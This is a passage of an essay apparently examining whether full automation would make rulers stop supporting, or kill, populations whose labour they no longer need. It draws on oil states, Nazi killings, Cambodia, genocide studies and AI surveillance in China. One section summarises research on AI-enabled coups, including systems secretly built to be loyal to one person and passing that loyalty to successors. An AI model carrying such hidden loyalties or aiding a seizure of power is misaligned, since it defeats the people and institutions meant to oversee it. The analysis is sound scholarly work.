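Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well, but its economy still depends mainly on people's work. Oil and gas make up between a fifth and a quarter of its GDP. The government saves most of its oil revenue in a fund and spends roughly the expected return, which covers about a quarter of the national budget. Most of the rest comes from taxes on wages, spending and ordinary businesses. A Norwegian government that ignored its citizens would lose that tax revenue and the next election. Under full automation, nearly all income would resemble oil income, so Norway's experience is evidence about a much milder change.

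Even the Gulf states need people. They employ millions of foreign workers and rely on human soldiers and police, some of them recruited abroad. They also need foreign customers and usually a foreign protector. Kuwait exists today because an American-led army drove out the Iraqis in 1991, and British officials helped remove the sultan who refused to build schools in Oman. A large automated state that made most of what it used and had its own advanced weapons could ignore foreign pressure, but a small one that rented its AI from a foreign company might be as dependent on foreigners as Kuwait.

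When oil income falls, governments may have to bargain with their people. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a study of 36 countries that had passed their peak output, found that governments became more accountable as production declined. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in 2028. If Drago and Laine are right that AI income would not run out, citizens of an automated state could not count on falling income to make their government more accountable.

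AI differs from oil in ways that make the prospects better. It could bring in far more money per head than oil does in most countries, so rulers could more easily afford to support people. The profits would also go first to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy. Private ownership does not fully protect democracy, though, because companies can influence politics too. Smith and Waldner describe research on American states finding that, even where oil and coal were privately owned, more income from them went with less competitive elections for governor.

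## Mass killing that destroyed useful labour

Unlike the oil states, which keep alive many people whose labour they do not need, some governments have killed millions of people whose labour they badly needed. If people were killed because they were useless, most victims of mass killing should be people their killers could do without, and such people should seldom be safe. Nazi Germany is the best test of this, because it made decisions about several groups within a few years and left records of its reasons.

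### Disabled patients

In 1920 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche and the lawyer Karl Binding published a short book arguing that doctors should be free to end the lives of incurable patients, whose upkeep Hoche called a burden on the country. Nazi propagandists later called such people "useless eaters". In October 1939 Hitler signed a letter authorising doctors to kill them, and backdated it to 1 September, the first day of the war. The programme, known as T4 after its Berlin address, gassed 70,273 patients between January 1940 and August 1941.

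Asylums had to fill in a form for each patient stating what work the patient did and how well. Historians led by Gerrit Hohendorf and Maike Rotzoll compared about 3,000 files of murdered patients with those of survivors, and found that the ability to work was the trait that best distinguished the two groups. This is about as close as history comes to a government killing people for economic uselessness. But from the summer of 1940, T4 killed Jewish patients regardless of what work they could do.

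A T4 statistician put the saving in food and care at 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or roughly 3.50 a day for each person killed. That was less than 0.2% of what Germany was spending on its armed forces. The cost of care helps to explain which patients the doctors chose, but it is a weak reason for setting up six gassing centres. Officials also wanted hospital beds for wounded soldiers. Nazi doctors believed that disabled people damaged the nation's heredity and had been sterilising them since 1934, about 400,000 people in all.

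Other countries had similar patients and similar theories of heredity, but only Germany carried out mass killing. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, but none set out to kill its patients. In France under German occupation, the uselessness of psychiatric patients led to neglect, and about 45,000 of them died of hunger and related diseases. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen found no plan to kill them. Official rations were too small to live on, and people locked in an asylum could not buy food on the black market. In December 1942 the Vichy government granted the patients extra rations.

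German patients also had relatives, many of whom guessed what had happened. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killings and warned that crippled soldiers and worn-out workers would be next. Hitler stopped the gassing three weeks later, although by then T4 had also reached its original target of about 70,000 deaths. Doctors went on killing more quietly with drugs and starvation diets. Most estimates of the final toll, including children and patients in occupied countries, are around 250,000.

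### The Hunger Plan

German officials drew up a far larger scheme before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Kay (2013) describes how planning staffs developed it between the end of 1940 and June 1941 from an idea of Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the food ministry. Ukraine and southern Russia produced more grain than they consumed. Under the plan, the German army and public would take that surplus, and the cities and northern regions that depended on it would go without.

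Guidelines of 23 May 1941 stated that tens of millions of people in those regions would become "superfluous" and would have to die or move to Siberia. Many of them were skilled factory workers. They were superfluous only because the planners wanted their food and had decided to do without most Soviet industry.

Historians disagree about how firmly the government and army had committed themselves to this. The minutes of a meeting on 2 May 1941, one of the key documents, recorded that "tens of millions" would starve. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, a reply to an earlier article by Kay, points out that the minutes are the only surviving record of the meeting, and objects that historians have interpreted individual words by present-day standards.

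The plan mostly failed. The economic historian Adam Tooze explains in the interview *The Nazi killing mentality* that Germany had too few troops behind the lines to starve 30 to 40 million people. About a million civilians died in Leningrad, which the army surrounded, but people in most other cities could still walk to the villages and barter for food.

### Soviet prisoners of war

The German army took about 3.35 million Soviet prisoners in 1941, and by February 1942 about two million of them were dead. *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war*, published by Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten, the foundation that runs Saxony's memorial sites, explains that the army intentionally set rations at a level that starved thousands to death. In November 1941 the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, told senior officers that prisoners who did not work "have to starve", although many could not work because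 the army had already starved them.

Hitler and his generals had expected a short war, after which German soldiers would go back to their jobs. When the advance stalled, the shortage of workers became critical. On 31 October 1941 Hitler ordered the use of Soviet prisoners in German industry. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor*, he authorised better treatment for them in January 1942. The next month Werner Mansfeld, a senior labour official, complained that 3.9 million Russians had been available and only 1.1 million were left.

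The new policy saved lives. Rations rose and the death rate fell, although hunger and disease pushed it up again in 1943 and 1944. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* reports that about 3.3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent of those captured, had died by the end of the war. Fewer than 4 per cent of British and American prisoners died in German hands. The British and Americans were no better as workers than the Soviets, so usefulness cannot explain so large a gap. German leaders saw Soviet prisoners as racially inferior and as obstacles to the conquest of "living space", and they had more to lose if Britain and America retaliated against German captives.

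### Jews working for the war economy

While the need for labour was improving the position of Soviet prisoners, the same government was killing Jews who already worked for it.

| Date | Soviet prisoners and civilians | Jews |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 1941 | Hitler orders prisoners to work in German industry | The ministry for the occupied east tells officials to disregard economic interests |
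| January–March 1942 | Hitler authorises better treatment; a new labour office begins bringing in civilians | The SS begins gassing Jews at Belzec in occupied Poland |
| July–December 1942 | More than a million Soviet civilians are working in Germany | The SS kills most of the Jews still alive in central Poland |
| November 1943 | Prisoners' death rates are rising again | SS and police shoot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in two days |

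Hinrich Lohse governed the Baltic states and part of Belarus, where the German army used Jewish craftsmen in its workshops. In November 1941 he asked his ministry in Berlin whether he was to have all Jews killed regardless of age, sex and economic interests. The ministry answered on 18 December that economic considerations should "fundamentally remain unconsidered".

In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in central Poland, protested that industry there employed 300,000 Jews, about 100,000 of them skilled. The army soon retired him. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, agreed to keep some workers in SS camps, but wrote that they too should disappear one day, as Hitler wished. The 42,000 people shot in November 1943 were held in such camps, and many of them were making uniforms for the army. Jewish prisoners had revolted at Treblinka in August and Sobibor in October,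 and Himmler feared more revolts.

Being able to work delayed death for some Jews and gave a minority the chance to outlive the Nazi regime, but it did not change the policy of extermination. The ghetto in Łódź, with its textile workshops, still held about 75,000 Jews in the summer of 1944, long after the SS had emptied nearly all the others. The SS then sent most of them to Auschwitz. When about 430,000 Jews arrived there from Hungary that year, SS doctors selected perhaps a quarter for work and had the rest gassed at once.

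The historian Ulrich Herbert points out that the millions of Soviet and Polish forced labourers made Jewish workers easier to replace. As on the sugar islands, a general shortage of labour gave little protection to any particular worker. But new workers needed training, and each replacement left one worker fewer for a mine or farm that was also short of labour. The government accepted this loss of labour as it began to lose the war.

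### Did the Nazis kill because of surplus population?

Richard Rubenstein, who defended Willhelm's fears about automation, had already set out a general theory of surplus people in *The Age of Triage* (1983). He argued that as economies become more efficient, they keep producing people they have no place for, and that governments have got rid of these people through emigration, famine and finally murder. He put the English enclosures, the Irish famine and the Holocaust in one sequence. In his account, Jews in eastern Europe lost their position as traders and craftsmen when a Christian middle class arose to compete with them.

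Rubenstein counted people as surplus if, for any reason, they could find no viable role in their society. This definition is too broad to explain much. The Nazis barred Jewish doctors, lawyers and shopkeepers from their occupations during the 1930s, which made them surplus by his definition. But they lost their roles because the government was persecuting them, so the loss cannot explain why the persecution began.

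In *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (1991), translated as *Architects of Annihilation*, Götz Aly and Susanne Heim studied the economists, agronomists and population experts who advised the German administration in occupied Poland. Many of these experts believed that the Polish countryside held millions more people than it could employ, and that thousands of tiny Jewish shops and workshops were holding back development. They thought that removing the Jews would free homes, businesses and jobs for Poles leaving the land. Aly and Heim concluded that such planning was one of the causes of the Holocaust and not only a justification for it.

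They showed that educated officials discussed mass death as an economic measure, which earlier historians had often overlooked. The historian Christopher Browning replied that the experts on the spot did not push consistently for killing. In early 1941 a German efficiency institute calculated that the Warsaw ghetto could not pay for its own food, and set out options that included subsidies, more work and underfeeding. The administrators who favoured work won that argument, and production was growing when the SS began deporting the ghetto's people to Treblinka in July 1942. Browning concluded that the decision to kill came from above and overrode local economic plans.

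Overpopulation in Poland also cannot explain why the Germans pursued Jews who lived far from Poland. In July 1944, with their armies retreating on every front, they shipped more than 1,700 Jews from Rhodes and Kos to the mainland and sent them by rail to Auschwitz.

Food shortages seem to have affected the pace of the killing more than its goal. Christian Gerlach, another historian, found that the administration in central Poland was under orders in August 1942 to deliver more grain to Germany. Its food office decided to feed only the 300,000 Jews who worked for the Germans, out of an estimated 1.5 million. The killing was already under way, but the demand for food was a reason to speed it up. History News Network's *The Next Genocide* argues that Hitler went to war because he thought Germany needed land and food, and that he also believed Jews and their ideas threatened this expansion.

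I can't find a version of the economic theory that explains Rhodes, or the ministry's reply to Lohse, without adding that the Nazis believed Jews were dangerous.

### Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge, communist guerrillas who won a civil war in April 1975, needed human labour as much as any modern government has. Within days they sent Phnom Penh's two million or so inhabitants to the countryside. They planned to raise rice yields to three tonnes a hectare, well over twice the pre-war average, and to export the surplus to pay for industry. They had few machines, so people had to dig the canals and plant the rice by hand.

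The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that 1.7 million people, about a fifth of the population, died in less than four years. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) gives 1.9 to 3.5 million, though few demographers would accept the upper figure. Perhaps half of the victims were executed, and the others died of hunger, overwork and untreated disease. When local officials could not meet their quotas, they handed over rice that villagers needed to eat, and the regime punished people for gathering their own food. Many of the hunger deaths therefore count as mass killing by the definitions used here, as in Ukraine.

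People from the cities, whom the regime called "new people", were in the most danger. Kiernan puts their death rate at 29 per cent, against 16 per cent for the villagers who had lived under the guerrillas before 1975. They were less used to farm work, but the regime also distrusted them. Officials told them that "to keep you is no gain, to lose you is no loss." François Ponchaud, a French priest who interviewed refugees, reported another saying, that one or two million young people would be enough to build the new Cambodia. A government trying to triple its harvest with hand tools needed far more than that. Its need for workers did not protect the new people, because its leaders either did not see the need or thought revolutionary spirit could make up for having fewer workers.

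The Khmer Rouge also blamed their failures on treason. When harvests fell short, they purged the officials responsible as saboteurs. In 1978 they killed at least 100,000 people in the Eastern Zone, a rice-growing region, because they suspected its people of sympathy with Vietnam. Vietnam invaded that December and overthrew them within two weeks.

### What usually comes before mass killing

These regimes may be unusual. De Waal, Meierhenrich and Zilkic (2012), in *How Mass Atrocities End*, observe that the perpetrators in both the Holocaust and Rwanda gave extermination at least as high a priority as their own survival, and warn against treating these two cases as the model for all others. Studies of many conflicts give a better idea of what is typical.

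Barbara Harff, a political scientist, examined genocides and "politicides", her word for campaigns to destroy a group because of its politics. Of the 37 that began between 1955 and 1998, all but one came during or just after an upheaval such as a civil war, revolution or coup. She compared 35 upheavals that led to genocide or politicide with 91 that did not, using conditions one year before.

The odds of genocide or politicide were 3.5 times as high under autocracies as under full or partial democracies, and 2.55 times as high where the rulers held an "exclusionary ideology", a belief that justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people. Earlier genocides, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority and low foreign trade also raised the risk. In Harff's model, a country in upheaval has a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide or politicide with none of these risk factors and a 90 per cent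 chance with all of them.

The result for ideology is weaker than it looks, because it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07) and Harff's category is very wide, covering strict Marxist states, apartheid South Africa and secular Turkey. The model correctly identified 26 of the 35 genocides, but it also flagged 25 crises that did not lead to one. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) re-tested the model with ten more years of data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment.

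Harff found that infant mortality, a proxy for poverty, made no difference once a crisis had begun. Poor people's work usually produces little, so this is some evidence against the idea that rulers kill people because their labour is worth little. The evidence is weak because a peasant who grows little for the market may still feed an army.

One of the most common reasons governments kill civilians is that their work helps the government's enemies. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) links mass killing to guerrilla war and concludes that it is often a calculated strategy, in which governments that cannot defeat guerrillas directly instead attack the civilians who supply them.

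Perkoski and Chenoweth also found a link between threat and mass killing in uprisings. Governments carried out mass killings in 92 of 135 violent uprisings (68 per cent) but only 40 of 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23 per cent). They suggest that armed rebels make leaders fear for their lives, and that troops ordered to fire on unarmed crowds may mutiny. But governments sometimes start killing before an uprising turns violent. Syria's 2011 uprising began with peaceful protests and became a civil war after the government shot at protesters.

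### What holds leaders back

*Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), by the political scientist Scott Straus, compares African countries in crisis, including some that avoided genocide. Rwanda and Sudan had genocides, but Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal did not, despite some of the same warning signs. Political Science Now's review of the book, also titled *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2016), calls its insistence that ideas matter as a cause its most important contribution.

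Straus's main explanation is what he calls founding narratives, the stories leaders tell about whom the country belongs to. Rwanda's rulers had long described their country as a Hutu nation, and Sudan's had described theirs as Arab and Muslim. When rebels threatened them, these rulers could easily present a whole ethnic group as the enemy. Côte d'Ivoire's first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had spent three decades praising dialogue between its peoples, and that story hindered later leaders who wanted to attack northerners.

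Straus also attributes some of the restraint to economic interests. Côte d'Ivoire's economy depended on cocoa, much of it grown by northerners and immigrants, and a campaign to destroy them would have ruined the harvest and the government's revenue. This is evidence that useful labour helps protect people, and it suggests that full automation would remove a real restraint. But Côte d'Ivoire had several restraints, and five countries are too few to measure how much each contributed.

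### How often it happens

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. Its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) estimates that a new mass killing begins in about 1.4 per cent of countries each year, or roughly two countries worldwide. If every country faced that risk each year, about half would have at least one new mass killing in fifty years. But the risk is concentrated, and about two-thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were among the 30 that the project's model ranked highest.

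The next edition, published in December 2025, ranked Myanmar, Chad and Sudan first. It ranked India fourth, with a 7.5 per cent chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) lists the roughly 30 variables in the model. They include coup attempts, battle deaths, discrimination and infant mortality, but none measures how much rulers need people's work.

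The number of new cases is a poor measure of how many people die, because one war can account for most of a year's deaths. Attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 people in 2025, up from 14,200 in 2024, mostly because of Sudan, according to Millet News' *Study warns world entering new era of escalating violence*. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that produced the figures, describes the number of civilians killed in Sudan as the highest since the Rwandan genocide.

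These rates do not carry over directly to an automated state, because most of the killings behind them took place in civil wars in fairly poor countries, and the threshold of 1,000 deaths is far below the destruction of a whole surplus population. They are still a starting point, since mass killing is rare in any one year even though most countries have many people whose work their rulers could easily spare.

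### What uselessness changes

Economic uselessness is neither necessary nor sufficient for mass killing. The Nazis and the Khmer Rouge killed workers they needed, while France did not murder its asylum patients and the Gulf states pay citizens whose labour they do not need. In most of these killings, the motive was a perceived threat, an ideology or both. The two are hard to separate because leaders' ideology often shapes whom they see as a threat. The men who killed Jewish children in Warsaw, for example, believed that Jews as a people were dangerous, though the children endangered nobody.

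Killing people is easier when their labour isn't needed, partly because fewer officials have a practical reason to oppose it. Lohse, Gienanth and Mansfeld objected because they had workshops to run or jobs to fill, not out of humanitarian concern. Such officials got better rations for Soviet prisoners, months or years of life for some Jewish workers, and nothing for most of the others. In a state where machines did the work, nobody would be short of workers, so an official who wanted to stop a massacre would have to argue from law, conscience or fear of the consequences.

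## What AI changes in the cost of force

Officials who needed workers sometimes slowed a massacre, but the armed forces carrying it out could stop it. Every ruler who has put down a revolt or killed a population has needed soldiers, police, drivers and clerks, any of whom could refuse. AI could let rulers do these things with far fewer people. It could also help them learn much more about who opposes them, which may give them less reason to kill.

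### When soldiers stop obeying

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Security forces defected, meaning that obedience broke down on a large scale, in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones.

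Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success over failure were 46 times higher when the army defected. Taken literally, a defection would raise a campaign's chance of success from one in five to more than nine in ten. But the estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish causes. Some soldiers probably changed sides because the government was already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989, so civil servants and other civilians must often have mattered as well.

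In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth gives Serbia in 2000 as an example of security forces shifting their loyalty. Chenoweth has also described a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot because he knew his children were in the crowd. Rulers can sometimes get round such ties by sending troops from elsewhere. In 1989 the commander of China's 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and brought in units from other regions, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

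### The policemen at Józefów

The best-known study of men who could have refused, *Ordinary men* (Browning, 1998), is much less encouraging. It follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men. Most were recent working-class conscripts from Hamburg who were too old for combat. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander ordered them to pick out the able-bodied Jewish men for labour and shoot everybody else. He told them that anyone who could not face the task did not have to take part. About a dozen men accepted, according to The Holocaust Chronicle, and the rest murdered 1,500 people.

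More men avoided shooting later, but Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, never became killers. Fear of punishment does not explain why the others obeyed. In 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment they all said they had feared. The SS had not picked these men for their brutality either. The battalion was what remained after better units had gone elsewhere, though a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party, a high share for working-class men. Two of the men who refused said they did not have to worry about promotion in the police because they had good civilian careers to return to.

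The policemen's work also became easier. At the largest shootings, other units did the killing while the battalion surrounded the town. When the men forced Jews onto trains to Treblinka, the victims died out of sight, and the men hardly felt that they had taken part. Browning attributes their participation more to conformity, career concerns and the distance from the victims that war and racism created than to fanatical belief. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen replied in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed willingly because German culture had taught them to hate Jews.

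On either account, the Serbian policeman and the Hamburg policemen differed in whom they saw in front of them. An elite's social ties do little to protect a despised minority, and the same is true of the chance that soldiers will refuse orders. Such a minority therefore has less to lose from automated forces than other groups do.

Killing helpless people also takes fewer men than controlling a hostile country. Together with other police units, Battalion 101 had shot 38,000 Jews by the end of 1943. By contrast, the Hunger Plan failed partly for lack of troops. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and used perhaps 190,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. AI could therefore make more difference to the number of people needed to control a majority than to the number needed to massacre a minority.

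### Replacing people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, examine the loss of this check in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people or even one could be enough to seize a country. The paper describes three ways in which this might happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone.
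- Someone at an AI company secretly builds loyalty to himself into systems that the army and government later adopt. Those systems might pass it on to the successors they help to design.
- A small group keeps the most capable AI to itself and uses it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone can respond.

A plotter would not have to automate a whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks. The three researchers want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, extends the first proposal to illegal orders in general. It warns against "AI henchmen", systems that serve their owner and obey the law only when it suits him.

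If developers followed this advice, machines might refuse more reliably than people. Only about one man in forty stepped out at Józefów, whereas every copy of a well-trained system would decline the same order. But anyone who could retrain the system could remove the rule from every copy at once, while a general who wants 500 men to kill has to find 500 who will do it.

Companies can also refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The president told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Almost immediately, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department, saying it kept similar limits. A supplier's refusal does little to prevent these uses if a rival will accept the work without such limits, just as one general's refusal did not save the protesters in Beijing.

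The weapons are advancing quickly, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones in Libya could attack retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found in 2025 that letting drones steer themselves over the last stretch, towards targets that people had chosen, raised their success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That July a Ukrainian brigade said that its drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without infantry, but operators were steering the machines remotely.

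Policing a city is harder for a machine than attacking a trench. A policing machine has to tell an organiser from a passer-by, make arrests and search flats, and somebody has to repair it. Killing indiscriminately doesn't require this precision, so machines capable of a massacre may arrive some years before machines that could replace a police force.

AI already does a good deal of surveillance work. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a surveillance system. The system would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from north-western China. The Stasi needed people to read letters and listen to calls, but language models can monitor the communications of millions of people at once.

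### Better information and more selective repression

Dictators generally don't know which of their subjects hate them, because people hide opinions that could send them to prison. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that this ignorance is one reason dictators provide welfare. If a ruler cannot find the radicals who might organise a protest, he can still keep moderates content enough not to join. Once he can identify the radicals, locking them up may be cheaper than providing welfare.

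Suppose a town has 100 potential organisers. The government can either fund clinics that keep everyone else quiet, for $5 million a year, or jail the organisers, for $10,000 a year per prisoner. If only one arrest in ten catches one of them, the police have to jail 1,000 people to remove all 100. That costs $10 million a year, twice as much as the clinics. If half of arrests are correct, they have to jail only 200 people, which costs $2 million. With these invented figures, prison is cheaper than the clinics once more than one arrest in five is correct.

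Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police system that links population databases, identity checks at stations and hotels, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. Counties received it at different times, so he could compare how spending and arrests changed in places with and without it. After the first phase, completed in about 40 prefectures by 2005, security spending was between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, depending on the method of estimation. Welfare spending grew less than in places without the system. The total shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 per cent larger than the rise in security spending, so that rise could not account for all of it.

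For the second phase, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties that piloted the camera systems had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. This increase is only one extra recorded prisoner per county in ten years, and activists' lists miss many cases. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

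Facial recognition seems to reduce protest as well. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to police contracts with facial-recognition firms. Police bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. Because they bought it where they expected trouble, simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it worked. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that makes protests more likely had a weaker effect where the police already had a lot of AI.

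Where police had bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was smaller by a quarter, or by about half if they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools. The main estimate for AI alone is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, and the count of unrest includes public demands and threats as well as protests.

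Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the best direct evidence that AI reduces a ruler's need for people in uniform. But surveillance may not make people more obedient for long. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that Chinese citizens under surveillance follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with.

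These studies cover a stable government that was not at war, but the political scientist Anita Gohdes studied Syria, where the government was killing people on a huge scale. In *Repression Technology* (2020), she used software to sort reports of more than 60,000 killings between June 2013 and April 2015 into targeted ones, such as the execution of a particular activist, and untargeted ones, such as shelling. A larger share of the killings were targeted in provinces where the government allowed more internet access. She argues that the government read people's messages to find its victims, and lost that information when it cut the connection.

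Gohdes's result could partly reflect where the fighting was, because a government tends to shell the same places that it cuts off. She adjusted for this with data on territorial control, but internet access was not assigned at random. Better information changed whom the government killed, but her evidence doesn't show that it reduced the total number of people killed.

Surveillance does not reliably prevent massacres either. A UN fact-finding mission reported that Iran had used drones and facial recognition to enforce its dress code for women. In January 2026, Iran cut off the internet and its forces shot large numbers of protesters. The government put the dead at 3,117, while the activist news agency HRANA counted more than 7,000. Better information can also lengthen the list of targets. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000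 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

### Xinjiang

The fullest example of advanced surveillance used against a distrusted population is Xinjiang, the home region of about 12 million Uyghurs. After riots in 2009 and several deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, the Chinese government began a campaign against terrorism and "extremism" in 2014. From 2016 the police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and household visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours.

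Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year show how broad this "targeting" was. In one week of June 2017 the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and arrested another 706. Outside estimates of the camps' peak population run to a million or more, but nobody has a reliable count. Former detainees described beatings, rape and political indoctrination. China says the camps were vocational schools and all the students had graduated by the end of 2019. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported charging more than 500,000 people between 2017 and 2021, and many received long prison sentences.

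The technology did not replace people in Xinjiang, at least at first. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the region advertised about 90,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in local families' homes.

The Chinese government also wanted the Uyghurs' labour. A government white paper in 2020 reported moving an average of 2.76 million "surplus" rural workers a year into other jobs, mostly within Xinjiang. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that more than 80,000 Uyghurs went to factories in other provinces between 2017 and 2019. People who could be sent to a camp for refusing had little choice, though China says they went voluntarily. Officials called people surplus and then made them work, an option that full automation would remove.

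Official statistics show that Xinjiang's birth rate halved in two years, from 16 births per 1,000 inhabitants in 2017 to 8 in 2019. The UN human rights office reported in 2022 that Xinjiang had 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole, and found credible signs of coercion. China says that it had begun to apply its birth limits equally to all ethnic groups, and that women were marrying later and getting more education. It also points out that the Uyghur population grew by 1.6 million between 2010 and 2020, though most of that growth came before the crackdown.

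Lawyers disagree about whether China's treatment of the Uyghurs is genocide. The US government declared it genocide and crimes against humanity in January 2021, although *Foreign Policy* reported that some State Department lawyers thought the evidence too weak to prove genocide. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, found that China had committed both. It based its finding of genocide solely on the measures to prevent births, and found no evidence of mass killing. The UN human rights office said that the detentions might be crimes against humanity and did not use the word genocide. China rejects all these findings, and no international court has ruled on them.

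By the definitions used here, Xinjiang is a case of repression and exclusion. People died in custody, but no evidence has emerged of a plan to kill Uyghurs in large numbers. The no-revolt calculation would predict this, since the government had too much control to fear a successful uprising. But other explanations fit equally well. The government wanted workers and foreign trade, and it claimed to be turning Uyghurs into loyal citizens, which it could not do by killing them. The case also shows that "selective" repression can still reach many people, since a system that was supposed to find terrorists detained hundreds of thousands.

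### Easier killing and weaker motives

AI affects both the harm a ruler would suffer from killing a group and what he would gain by it. Suppose that killing the group would do him 30 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale, through mutinies, sanctions and the risk of a coup, and would remove a danger of revolt worth 20. He leaves the group alone. If obedient machines reduce the harm to 10, he gains by killing the group. If surveillance also reduces the danger of revolt to 5, he no longer gains, because he is already nearly safe.

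So far, AI surveillance has arrived before automated armies. Police forces have used facial recognition for years, while armies still depend on people. If this order holds, a secure government may feel little need to kill by the time it has machines that can. The danger of killing is greater under governments that buy armed drones but have poor information and weak control, as many do in civil wars. It is also greater during a coup or a disputed succession, when several people may control automated weapons and none of them feels safe.

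Control does less to weaken other motives, such as ideology. Perfect information about the Jews of Warsaw would only have helped the SS find the ones in hiding. Records that officials collect for ordinary purposes can later help killers. Dutch population registers listed people's religion, which helped the German occupiers find Jews, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died. Rwandan identity cards stated each person's ethnic group, and in 1994 militiamen at roadblocks used them to decide whom to kill. A surveillance system can outlast the government that built it, so people whom one ruler has no reason to kill could be easy for the next ruler to find.

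## Whether a fully automated state would keep paying for its people

A ruler with no reason to kill people may still have no reason to feed them. Under full automation, people without property would depend on what the owners of the machines gave them or what a government collected from those owners in tax.

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, thinks their fate depends partly on whether there is enough to go round. He first set out this idea in an essay, Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011), and turned it into a book in 2016. Frase assumes that machines can do most work. He then asks whether a small class still owns everything, and whether the world has solved its ecological problems, so that energy and materials are plentiful. The answers give four possible societies:

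| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism | Socialism |
| Hierarchy | Rentism | Exterminism |

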